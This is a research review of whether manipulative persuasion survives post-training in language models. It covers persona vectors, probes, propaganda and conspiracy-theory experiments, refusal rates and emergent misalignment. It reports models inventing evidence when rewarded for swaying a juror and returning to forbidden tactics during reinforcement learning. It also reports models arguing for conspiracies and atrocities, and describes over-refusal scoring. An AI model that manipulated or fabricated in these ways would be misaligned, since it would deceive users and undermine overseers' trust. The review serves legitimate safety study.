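Moskvoretskii and colleagues define "evil" as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to people out of malice. This definition includes manipulation but ties it to malice, whereas a copywriter who invents a deadline usually just wants to make a sale. In one of the descriptions used to build the vector, Alex's words are "crafted not to persuade, but to wound".

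The steered text also suggests that the vector contains a lot besides manipulation. In one sample, the model had to continue a sentence about how Alex would advise someone to influence others without their knowledge. A con artist would have plenty to say about this. The steered model suggested killing them, and then went off into a story about a shooting. (The judge gave this sample 91 for evil and 19 for coherence, so it isn't the model's best work.)

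When the researchers sorted the evil continuations by motive, the most common kind was instrumental, in which harm is a means to some other end. That motive fits manipulation better than sadism. The examples they used to extract "evil" from dialogues also include recognisable manipulation tactics. In one, Alex advises a friend to bring up a colleague's secret whenever the colleague needs to feel scared or guilty. The researchers did not count such tactics in the steered replies, so it is unclear how much the vector increased them.

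Marks and colleagues report that Chen's team broke the "evil" vector down further with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that decomposes activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The vector contained features that the researchers labelled "psychological manipulation", "insults" and "conspiracy theories", and each was active on pretraining text that illustrated its label. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a representation of manipulation comes from pretraining and remains in an assistant. But the manipulation feature, like any such trace, may mostly serve to recognise manipulation, for example in a consumer agency's explanation of how a scam works.

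"Sycophantic" is a narrower trait. In the descriptions, Alex abandons his opinions at the first sign of disagreement and praises whatever the other person believes. In one situation, he is asked whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend thinks. The vector therefore covers something close to flattery, which is a persuasion tactic when a speaker uses it to win someone over. So there is better evidence that flattery survives post-training as a capability than there is for false scarcity or appeals to fear.

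### Probes that recognise persuasion

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to tell whether a conversation had persuaded someone and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They had GPT-4o write the training conversations, about 100 for each label, and tested the probes on two other collections, one of which contained conversations where real people asked each other to donate to charity.

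The success probe could often identify when the listener made a decision. In one conversation, its estimate fell sharply as the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. The probe had apparently learned to associate friendliness with agreement. In another conversation, the strategy probe detected three explicit appeals to credibility, but it also assigned credibility a fairly high probability before any clear appeal had appeared.

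The strategy probe's accuracy is hard to judge because GPT-4's labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore compared the probe's results with GPT-4.1-Nano's, and found that they matched more closely than Llama's answers did when it was asked for the strategy directly.

These probes detect persuasion in text that someone else wrote. They show that Llama's activations contain information about an emotional appeal when it reads one, but not that this information affects what Llama writes. The three strategies also don't separate rational persuasion from manipulation, since a true warning and an invented one both appeal to emotion. The researchers leave manipulation to future work and did not compare a base model with the assistant trained from it.

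*Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares how three base models and their assistant versions represent emotion. Keeman wrote short scenes that imply a strong feeling without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and an urn. Probes distinguished these scenes from neutral ones perfectly in all six models, so post-training evidently did not damage the ability to detect that a situation is emotionally charged. This is weak evidence that manipulative tactics survive, because the same ability is needed to comfort people as well as to exploit their grief or fear.

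A probe can also read features that have little influence on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 when the model was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Only about 12% of the features the probe relied on most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing the features in both groups changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. If persuasion probes are similar, developers could train an assistant until a probe no longer detected manipulation and still leave much of the computation that produces manipulation unchanged.

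### Choosing a character or building a behaviour

The persona selection model gives one explanation for why early vectors would still work in an assistant. If post-training only selects and refines one of the base model's characters, the others remain, including the con artist the model learned to simulate in order to predict scam emails. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", for the older idea that post-training changes relatively little. Researchers have since examined the internals of models at different stages of training, and their findings complicate that idea.

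Marks and colleagues collect several findings that support the selection account. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its assistant too, so most features seem to keep their meaning. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists in base models, where it represents helpful, professional people. Features that are active when humans in pretraining text are sycophantic or secretive also make the Assistant behave that way when researchers strengthen them, though this result has the same weakness as other steering experiments. The "persona binding" that Minder and colleagues found necessary also fits the selection account.

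The rival view is that post-training can build new behaviour. Some features exist only in post-trained models, and they tend to concern things that assistants do and ordinary text doesn't, such as refusing requests or responding to false information. In one study these features made up less than 1% of the total, but that share may understate what is new, because researchers might find features that come from human text easier to interpret than features created by preference training. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. In another experiment, though, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data.

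The two views predict different things about manipulation:

- If post-training selects a character, an assistant that manipulates people should do it much as people do, using the features that are active on human flatterers and con artists. Tactics should also come in groups. Rewarding an assistant for invented deadlines would make it more like a dishonest seller, and so more likely to use guilt and false promises as well.
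- If post-training builds new behaviour, preference training could discover ways of pleasing raters that no human seller uses, such as some odd combination of length, layout and wording. These need not come with any other dishonest habits, and a persona vector taken from a base model would probably miss them.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility that would be harder to detect. If developers train an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until it finds one the user responds to. The switching would serve to hold the user's attention even if each character were sincere and had no tendency to manipulate anyone, so a search for manipulative traits in the individual characters would find nothing.

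For broad traits such as malice, the evidence favours the view that post-training selects among traits learned in pretraining. There is much less evidence about tactics that a model might learn from its raters, and the balance between selection and new learning could change as developers use more computation for post-training. Marks and colleagues expect this increase to create more room for new behaviour, but they did not notice their account getting worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

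One useful test is to give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same unfinished sales letter, with no chat format, and count how often each makes up a shortage of the product. This needs no access to activations, and it is possible because a released model usually continues plain text much as a base model would when the text has no chat markers. For example, given a request for a poem about cats without those markers, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and continued the file.

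However, the Assistant's character does affect such text. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a request to help poison a city's water, and had the model complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the assistant invented fewer shortages than the base model in the sales letter, the Assistant's character could be the reason, and the model might still write as the con artist if asked to directly.

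## How far does safety training reduce manipulative writing on request?

When someone asks outright for propaganda, some released assistants write it nearly every time and others refuse. Safety training, the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful output, can almost eliminate propaganda from a model that would otherwise write it. In studies that have separated willingness from ability, the models that produce less manipulative text are less willing to write it, and there is little sign that they are less able to.

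### Asking for propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) had a model extract one-sentence theses from 1,000 news articles. One thesis was that Bahrain is ready to welcome more Filipino workers. They then told three assistants to turn such theses into biased, urgent articles that left out every opposing view.

The researchers trained two detectors to measure the results. The first is a classifier that labels a whole article as propaganda or not. It had an F1 score of 0.98 on test articles, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are propaganda with the share of propaganda articles that the classifier flags. Three people also checked the classifier on articles written by Llama 3.1. One read 200 articles and disagreed with it about 13, all of which it had flagged as propaganda and the reader considered neutral. The other two read 100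 each and disagreed about one and four articles, respectively.

The second detector checks each sentence for six techniques: name-calling, loaded language, casting doubt, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. Its average F1 was 0.82. Its labels for "doubt" matched human judgments so poorly that the researchers dropped that technique from their main comparisons. Agreement on the other five ranged from fairly weak for exaggeration to good for loaded language. The detector mistakenly flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language, and a prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. The counts are good enough to compare large groups of articles, but not to judge a single article. They also don't cover invented deadlines or shortages.

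The classifier labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4, which preceded GPT-4o, refused the same request, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to produce propaganda, the classifier still flagged 99% of its articles.

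All three assistants used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists did. GPT-4o used appeals to fear about four times as often as the human writers and flag-waving about three times as often, but Llama used only about a third as much name-calling as they did. The comparison is a little unfair because the request demanded a passionate tone and an extreme position, while people who write for propaganda sites may want their articles to pass as news. It shows that these assistants could still produce the techniques in quantity after post-training, but not how they would write if the request left the style open.

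### Training Llama 3.1 to stop

Jose and colleagues then tried to train Llama 3.1 not to write propaganda. For each of the 1,000 theses, they paired a neutral article with a propagandistic one. SFT used only the neutral articles, while DPO used both articles in each pair. A third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines the two kinds of training in a single run. The model learns to imitate the neutral article, while a second term in the objective lowers the odds of the propagandistic one.

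The researchers then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new theses, using a request whose wording had not appeared in the training data.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The real reduction may be even larger. The classifier also flagged 14.4% of the neutral news articles that the original Llama wrote on request, so the 14% and 10% could be mostly false alarms. Two people who read 50 of the ORPO articles found one piece of propaganda between them. The original model's neutral articles contained two or three techniques each, so an ORPO model asked for propaganda seems to write ordinary news.

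It is less clear why the model trained with DPO still produced more propaganda than the one trained with ORPO. DPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point (see the formula in the first section), and ORPO does not. That would explain the difference, but so might the particular settings used, which the experiment did not vary.

In these tests, the model produced less propaganda in response to one kind of request, which could happen whether training removed the ability to write it or only suppressed it. Two details of the training make suppression more likely. First, the SFT version learned only to answer such requests with a neutral article, which doesn't require forgetting how to write a frightening one, yet it lowered the propaganda rate nearly as much as ORPO did. Second, the researchers froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. Whatever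 the original Llama used to write propaganda was therefore still in the network, and the added weights changed the output. The GPT-2 experiment on toxic language had a similar result, although its training could change all the weights.

The addition may nonetheless block the old behaviour so thoroughly that no prompt can bring it back. Researchers could test this by asking for the same rhetoric in a different form, such as a demagogue's speech in a novel, or by measuring how quickly the model relearns propaganda, but Jose and colleagues did neither. They also didn't check whether the trained model could still identify propaganda or write a passionate but honest appeal, which a user might well want. And because they started from a finished assistant, their results don't measure how much propaganda Meta's own post-training had already suppressed.

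### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be accurate

Text can mislead without name-calling or appeals to fear, and a detector that looks for such techniques would miss it. Costello and colleagues studied misleading arguments in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it.

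Standard GPT-4o, given a prompt that allowed it to invent evidence, argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Participants' belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4o argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.9 points. A version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove nearly all its safeguards also complied 97% of the time. It raised belief by 13.6 points, and the difference between the two versions' increases was small enough to be chance. OpenAI's safety training evidently did almost nothing to prevent this kind of persuasion.

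Changing the prompt did much more. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the conspiracy theories, the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. To follow the instruction this well, the model must have been able to distinguish true claims from false ones fairly well, so its earlier falsehoods mostly reflected a propensity to make false claims rather than an inability to recognize them.

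The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, GPT-4o did not promote the theory at all. It often started laying out facts and ended up arguing the other side, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations it still argued for the theory, but with only 64% of the earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. Their figures suggest a more even split. If GPT-4o had complied every time at 64% of its former strength, belief would have risen by about

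0.64 × 11.9 ≈ 7.6 points.

So weaker persuasion accounts for roughly four of the seven points by which the effect shrank, and changing sides for the other three.

The persuasion that remained came mostly from true statements. A model can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context, or pair two accurate claims so that they imply something false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. El-Sayed and colleagues would call much of this cherry-picking. A rule that every claim must be true doesn't prevent it, and a fact-checker checking each claim separately won't find anything to correct.

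The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. This table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
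| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused outright in 15.6% of conversations, and in 62.5% it ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Nobody had told it to be accurate, so OpenAI's post-training had presumably built in something like the instruction from the third experiment. GPT-5.2 was able to persuade people, moving them 14 points in the direction it argued for, but it seldom promoted a conspiracy theory.

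Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro while making about half as many false claims, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the amount of information matters more than its accuracy.

### Will a model try at all?

Researchers can't ethically test whether a model can recruit people for terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only whether a model tries to persuade. Its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation contains 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: everyday facts, everyday opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that practically everyone considers harmful, such as murder and human trafficking.

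The model being tested is told to persuade a user of a claim. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the claim is at most 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judges whether each message attempts to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals. On a sample without refusals, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with the majority of three human readers 84% of the time. The test measures compliance because the instruction is explicit. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapts it to look for persuasion attempts that nobody requested.

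Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless claims. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 extreme claims, but it refused every time the researchers directly asked for help with the same acts. Its safety training had led it to refuse requests for help with a crime, but did not reliably make it refuse requests to talk someone else into committing one. A test that used only direct requests would not have revealed this.

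Inspect Evals' *APE*, a page in a public collection of AI tests, reports an independent rerun from March 2026 on three models from 2025. The figures are the percentage of claims for which the model tried to persuade the user in its first message.

| Model | Controversial issues | Conspiracy theories | Undermining human control | Extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 10 |
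| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 79 | 93 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 61 | 13 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 avoided the extreme topics but would argue for nearly anything else. OpenAI released o4-mini in the same month as GPT-4.1, but o4-mini was far more cautious. The middle columns are more relevant to ordinary manipulation than the last one, because the manipulation found in sales letters and political advertisements rarely involves advocating murder.

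In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, hardly ever tried to persuade on the extreme topics and refused 15–20% of the claims about conspiracies and human control. Both improved on the models the team had previously tested from the same product lines, but GPT-5.1 still seems much more willing to promote conspiracies than the older o4-mini.

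Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, complied with almost every request, even on extreme topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted only about 35% of the requests on those topics. The rates rose and fell across Gemini Pro releases with no clear trend. A model's tendency to refuse can evidently disappear between versions if its developer doesn't test for it.

Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering. It made an attempt on about 90% of the extreme topics with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference must be in propensity. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting, so more reasoning isn't a general remedy.

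*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared how often models refused politically sensitive requests and found no relationship with their number of parameters. Llama 3.1 8B was the most likely to refuse, while the similar-sized OLMo 7B was the most likely to comply. The study attributes such differences to the amount of explicit safety tuning by each developer. But the same Llama model complied when Jose and colleagues asked it to write propaganda, so even a model that refuses often may not refuse the request one is worried about.

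### Unwilling or unable?

Suppose three models are asked for a dishonest sales letter. One refuses, one writes a calm letter with no invented deadline, and one complies fully but writes a letter too clumsy to fool anyone. All three might score low on a manipulation test, although only the third lacks the ability to write a manipulative letter.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement between existing persuasion tests. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, including the recent Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model usually played the person to be persuaded. Eight of the tests gave stable results, and the average correlation between any two of their rankings of the models was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average rose to 0.34 when the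 researchers left out refusals, which they had scored as zero.

In one test, each model was asked to write 1,320 paragraphs supporting false factual claims, and GPT-4.1-mini then answered a question about the fact. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to support the claim 84% of the time, either by refusing or by correcting it. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, had the lowest rate, at 12%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, so a simple search for refusals would have counted it as compliant, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs.

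The more often a model declined, the lower it scored, with a correlation of −0.81. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues looked only at paragraphs that did support the false claim, the models that declined most also appeared to persuade best. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these paragraphs, compared with a median of 63%. If its corrections persuaded nobody of the false claim, its overall success rate would be about

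0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 33%.

A model that declined 12% of the time and otherwise succeeded at the median rate would reach

0.88 × 0.63 ≈ 55%.

The weaker persuader would therefore look considerably more dangerous. The 33% figure may be the right one for a company deciding whether to release a model with its safeguards in place, but it doesn't measure what the model could do without them.

The 91% probably overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage, because the model in effect chose which claims to support. It may have corrected the most absurd ones, which would also have been the hardest to argue persuasively. GPT-4.1-mini is also not a person, so the result may not hold for people. Even so, a model that succeeds this often when it complies can clearly still argue for a falsehood.

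Claude Fable 5.1's ability to manipulate people is harder to judge. The model ranked among the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of those three, OpenAI's secret-word game, it refused every round, so its result there doesn't measure its ability. Its skill at honest argument is some reason to think it could manipulate people too, but deceiving someone without being noticed may take additional skills.

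The smallest models were the most likely to lack the ability to write manipulatively, since they scored near the bottom on most of the tests. They also scored low on general knowledge and following instructions, so their weakness probably has little to do with safety training. For a large model that always refuses, the most direct way to check for the ability would be to give the same tasks to a version from before its safety training, but usually only the developer has that version.

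## Do the tactics return when a model is trained further?

Anyone can train an open model further and test whether these tactics return. After training on about a thousand honest arguments, one small assistant argued for more than twice as many conspiracy theories as before, although nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. Models rewarded for changing a listener's mind started inventing far more evidence. These changes happen quickly, but the experiments don't show whether the training revived tactics from pretraining or taught them from scratch.

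### What a fast return can prove

Relearning tests come mostly from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama 3.2 assistant unlearn a set of facts until it answered every question about them wrongly. When they retrained it on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it only on the others, much of the missing knowledge came back. One fact seldom reveals another, so the model must have kept the facts it seemed to have lost. Even retraining on harmless data brought knowledge back in most of the unlearned models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, likewise concludes that current methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it.

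This logic works less well for persuasion. Someone who reads fifty letters with invented deadlines can write another one, whether or not they already knew the tactic. A fast return is therefore evidence of suppression only if a model that never had the tactic learns it more slowly. Suppose an assistant starts inventing deadlines again after 50 example letters. If a model whose pretraining contained no such letters needs 5,000, the assistant still had most of what it needed to use the tactic. If that model also needs only 50, the tactic is just easy to learn. None of the persuasion experiments below includes a model that never had the tactic.

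A tactic's return after training on unrelated data would be more convincing evidence that it had survived, since unrelated examples can't teach it. But it is hard to know what counts as unrelated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sharing a topic with the forgotten material matters less for relearning than researchers had thought, and identified similar syntax as the cause. Training a model on honest sales letters might therefore lead it to write dishonest ones again because their sentences have a similar structure.

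### A thousand honest arguments

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant from Alibaba, on a collection of arguments about 56 fairly uncontroversial claims. They first removed the 280 deliberately deceptive arguments, which left 1,014. They trained a second copy on "evil" replies, which were harmful answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written to users' prompts.

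They then ran the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation without its instruction to persuade. The figures are the percentages of claims the assistant argued for in its first reply.

| Kind of claim | Before | After honest arguments | After "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 | 70 |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25 | 33 | 59 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 4 | 82 |

Each category has 100 claims, and the researchers trained each version only once. After the honest arguments, the rise for conspiracy theories is much too large to be chance, but the other two rises could be chance, and the last is a rise of four claims. In one of these conversations, the user condemned kidnapping and torturing someone's relative, and the model answered that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

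The model may have learned a one-sided style from the further training rather than returned to persuasion tactics from pretraining. Before this training, it usually mentioned both sides, even on whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled. Afterwards, it called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled". Every training example answered a claim with an argument, and the model trained on the full set three times, which is probably enough to teach this style from scratch.

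A one-sided style doesn't explain why the model took the conspiracy theorists' side, but a habit of contradicting people could. The simulated user always starts by rejecting the claim, so a model that had learned only this habit would score highly on the test. In most of the replies that Chang and colleagues print, the trained model does object to what the user has said. Researchers could check by having the user believe the conspiracy theory instead, but they would also have to count arguments against the claim, which this test doesn't do.

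The effects of the "evil" training are harder to explain as a change in style. Attempts to persuade doubters of harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%, while attempts to defend atrocities rose to 82%. The model had evidently learned something about which side to take. But the replies it was trained on were harmful, so it could have learned this from them rather than from pretraining.

Steering had much less effect than either kind of training. The researchers added persona vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating characters, first at single layers and then at all of them. The model displayed these traits, but its attempts to persuade rose slightly for some kinds of claim and fell for others, and it never argued for a plainly harmful act. The researchers also built a vector from 36 pairs of replies from the evaluation itself, where only one reply in each pair attempted persuasion, but it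 had no consistent effect either. If post-training had merely switched persuasion off, such a vector might be expected to switch it back on. Its failure is weak evidence against the simplest version of suppression, though the vector may just have been a poor one.

### Does persuasive training change more minds?

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how further training changes a model's effect on people's opinions. They had 835 Americans read texts about ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and rate their agreement before and after each text. Each participant saw texts from one of five sources, three of which were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that another developer had already altered to refuse fewer requests.

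| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after SFT on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Llama after conspiracy SFT and persuasive SFT | 0.178 |
| Llama after conspiracy SFT, persuasive SFT and preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Adding supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on persuasive arguments to the conspiracy training increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). Most of this gain came from people who initially disagreed, perhaps because the others could not move much further towards agreement. Preference training added 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text.

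The altered Llama still refused a prompt that asked it to be more persuasive, so the researchers used the conspiracy training to override its remaining refusals. Much of what might have held persuasion back was therefore gone before the persuasive training began, and the experiment can't show that persuasive training overcomes a developer's safety training. The researchers didn't test texts from the starting model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the conspiracy training made it more or less persuasive. Because all the persuasive training came after the conspiracy training, it might have had a different effect on an ordinary assistant.

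GPT-4 can't replace the missing comparison, because it differs from Llama in size, data and other ways. Its result is also surprising, because the researchers told it to persuade and gave it each participant's profile. Other experiments have found that written messages from similar models do change opinions.

The result for preference training is weaker than it looks. From the published averages and spreads, the 95% interval for its extra effect runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, while persuasive SFT had added 0.076. Preference training could therefore have added most of that amount again without the study detecting it. Dalmiere and colleagues also took the preference pairs from the same arguments as the SFT data, and used a learning rate ten times lower than the lowest they tried for persuasive SFT, so this stage may hardly have changed the model. (In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion training,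 by contrast, imitation added almost nothing and selection by a reward model helped.)

### Rewarding a model for changing minds

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counted the tactics its models used, which the last two experiments can't show because they measured attempts and opinions. Two small Qwen3 models played the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

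After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the shift towards conviction grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. Both models also invented more when trying to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

The models already invented evidence about once per trial, so the reward could amplify an existing tactic, much as the preference-training formula would predict. Some of what they learned seems new, though. The trained prosecutor used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which con artists rarely say but which suits a juror that reports a probability after every turn. The same Qwen model played the juror and labelled the tactics, and nobody has tested whether the trained prosecutors would sway people.

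One part of the study comes close to a relearning test. Before reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues gave the models written guidance on acceptable tactics and fine-tuned them on 614 performances that contained no forbidden ones. This reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 16% to 45%. Once reinforcement learning began rewarding persuasion, the models quickly went back to those tactics, even when they correctly listed what was prohibited in their written reasoning. Penalising forbidden tactics during reinforcement learning reduced them more, by 55% to 72%, but the models ended up less persuasive than they did without the penalty. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly hardly changed how often they used forbidden tactics.

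In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small assistants write pairs of sales pitches for real products, then trained the assistants on the pitches that simulated customers chose. They did the same for election messages and social media posts. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of assistant and behaviour, despite instructions to stay truthful.

The increases were mostly small in absolute terms. With the simplest training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, from about nine to about fifteen among 1,024 products. That version's share of sales barely changed, so the extra misrepresentation doesn't seem to have attracted customers. The only combination of model and task that improved was Llama writing social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%, depending on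 the training method.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on honest arguments changed how Qwen dealt with conspiracy theories, which were not in its training data. In a more dramatic effect of this kind, called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The assistant began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

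Emergent misalignment is one way a con-artist persona learned in pretraining could return, if it is still present in the assistant. Nadaf's experiment supports part of this idea. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant the same replies twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in its activations. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the speaker-derived directions to the original assistant's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

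The directions therefore existed before the model was trained on bad advice, but Nadaf found them in a finished assistant and leaves open whether they came from pretraining. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. That makes the drop to zero less impressive, because a model that never learned to give the advice could not generalize from it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that there is no general evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the data tended to get less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Changing the format while keeping the content,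 for example by rewriting medical advice as code, roughly halved the misalignment on average.

These results are hard to explain by a complete switch of character, but a malicious character could still take over more strongly on prompts that resemble the bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from the base model, as well as from the assistant, could predict how aligned the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to influence where misalignment spreads, but this doesn't establish that the misalignment itself comes from pretraining.

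For persuasion, the most useful result may be that misalignment spreads more easily across topics than across tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistants on harmful replies about medicine, finance or sport, where the task was to advise, tutor, criticise or summarise. Training on harmful medical advice readily led to harmful advice about sport, but less readily to harmful summaries. Chang's model likewise learned to answer claims about harmless topics with arguments, then did the same with claims about conspiracies, which doesn't require a hidden manipulative persona.

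Askin and colleagues also pretrained very small models from scratch on an artificial language. They gave each task two possible answers and arbitrarily called one "misaligned". Raising that answer's share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled how far it later spread on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference on the easiest.

### The missing controls

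*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a model that never had the behaviour. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI, filtering most of it out for one model and adding stories about well-behaved AI for another. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with the added stories chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. But when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, they all became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection.

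A model can evidently become misaligned in this way without training on much text about evil AI. But Tice and colleagues removed only text about AI and similar non-human minds, so even the filtered model was presumably trained on plenty of propaganda and sales copy. A proper control for persuasion would need pretraining data without either.

An easier control is to fine-tune on harmless data of the same kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for each harmful dataset it tests, and also checks whether the model has lost general ability or become less likely to refuse. For Chang's experiment, the matching data would be balanced answers about the same 56 claims. If training on these also made the model defend more conspiracy theories, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, perhaps because it weakens earlier safety training.

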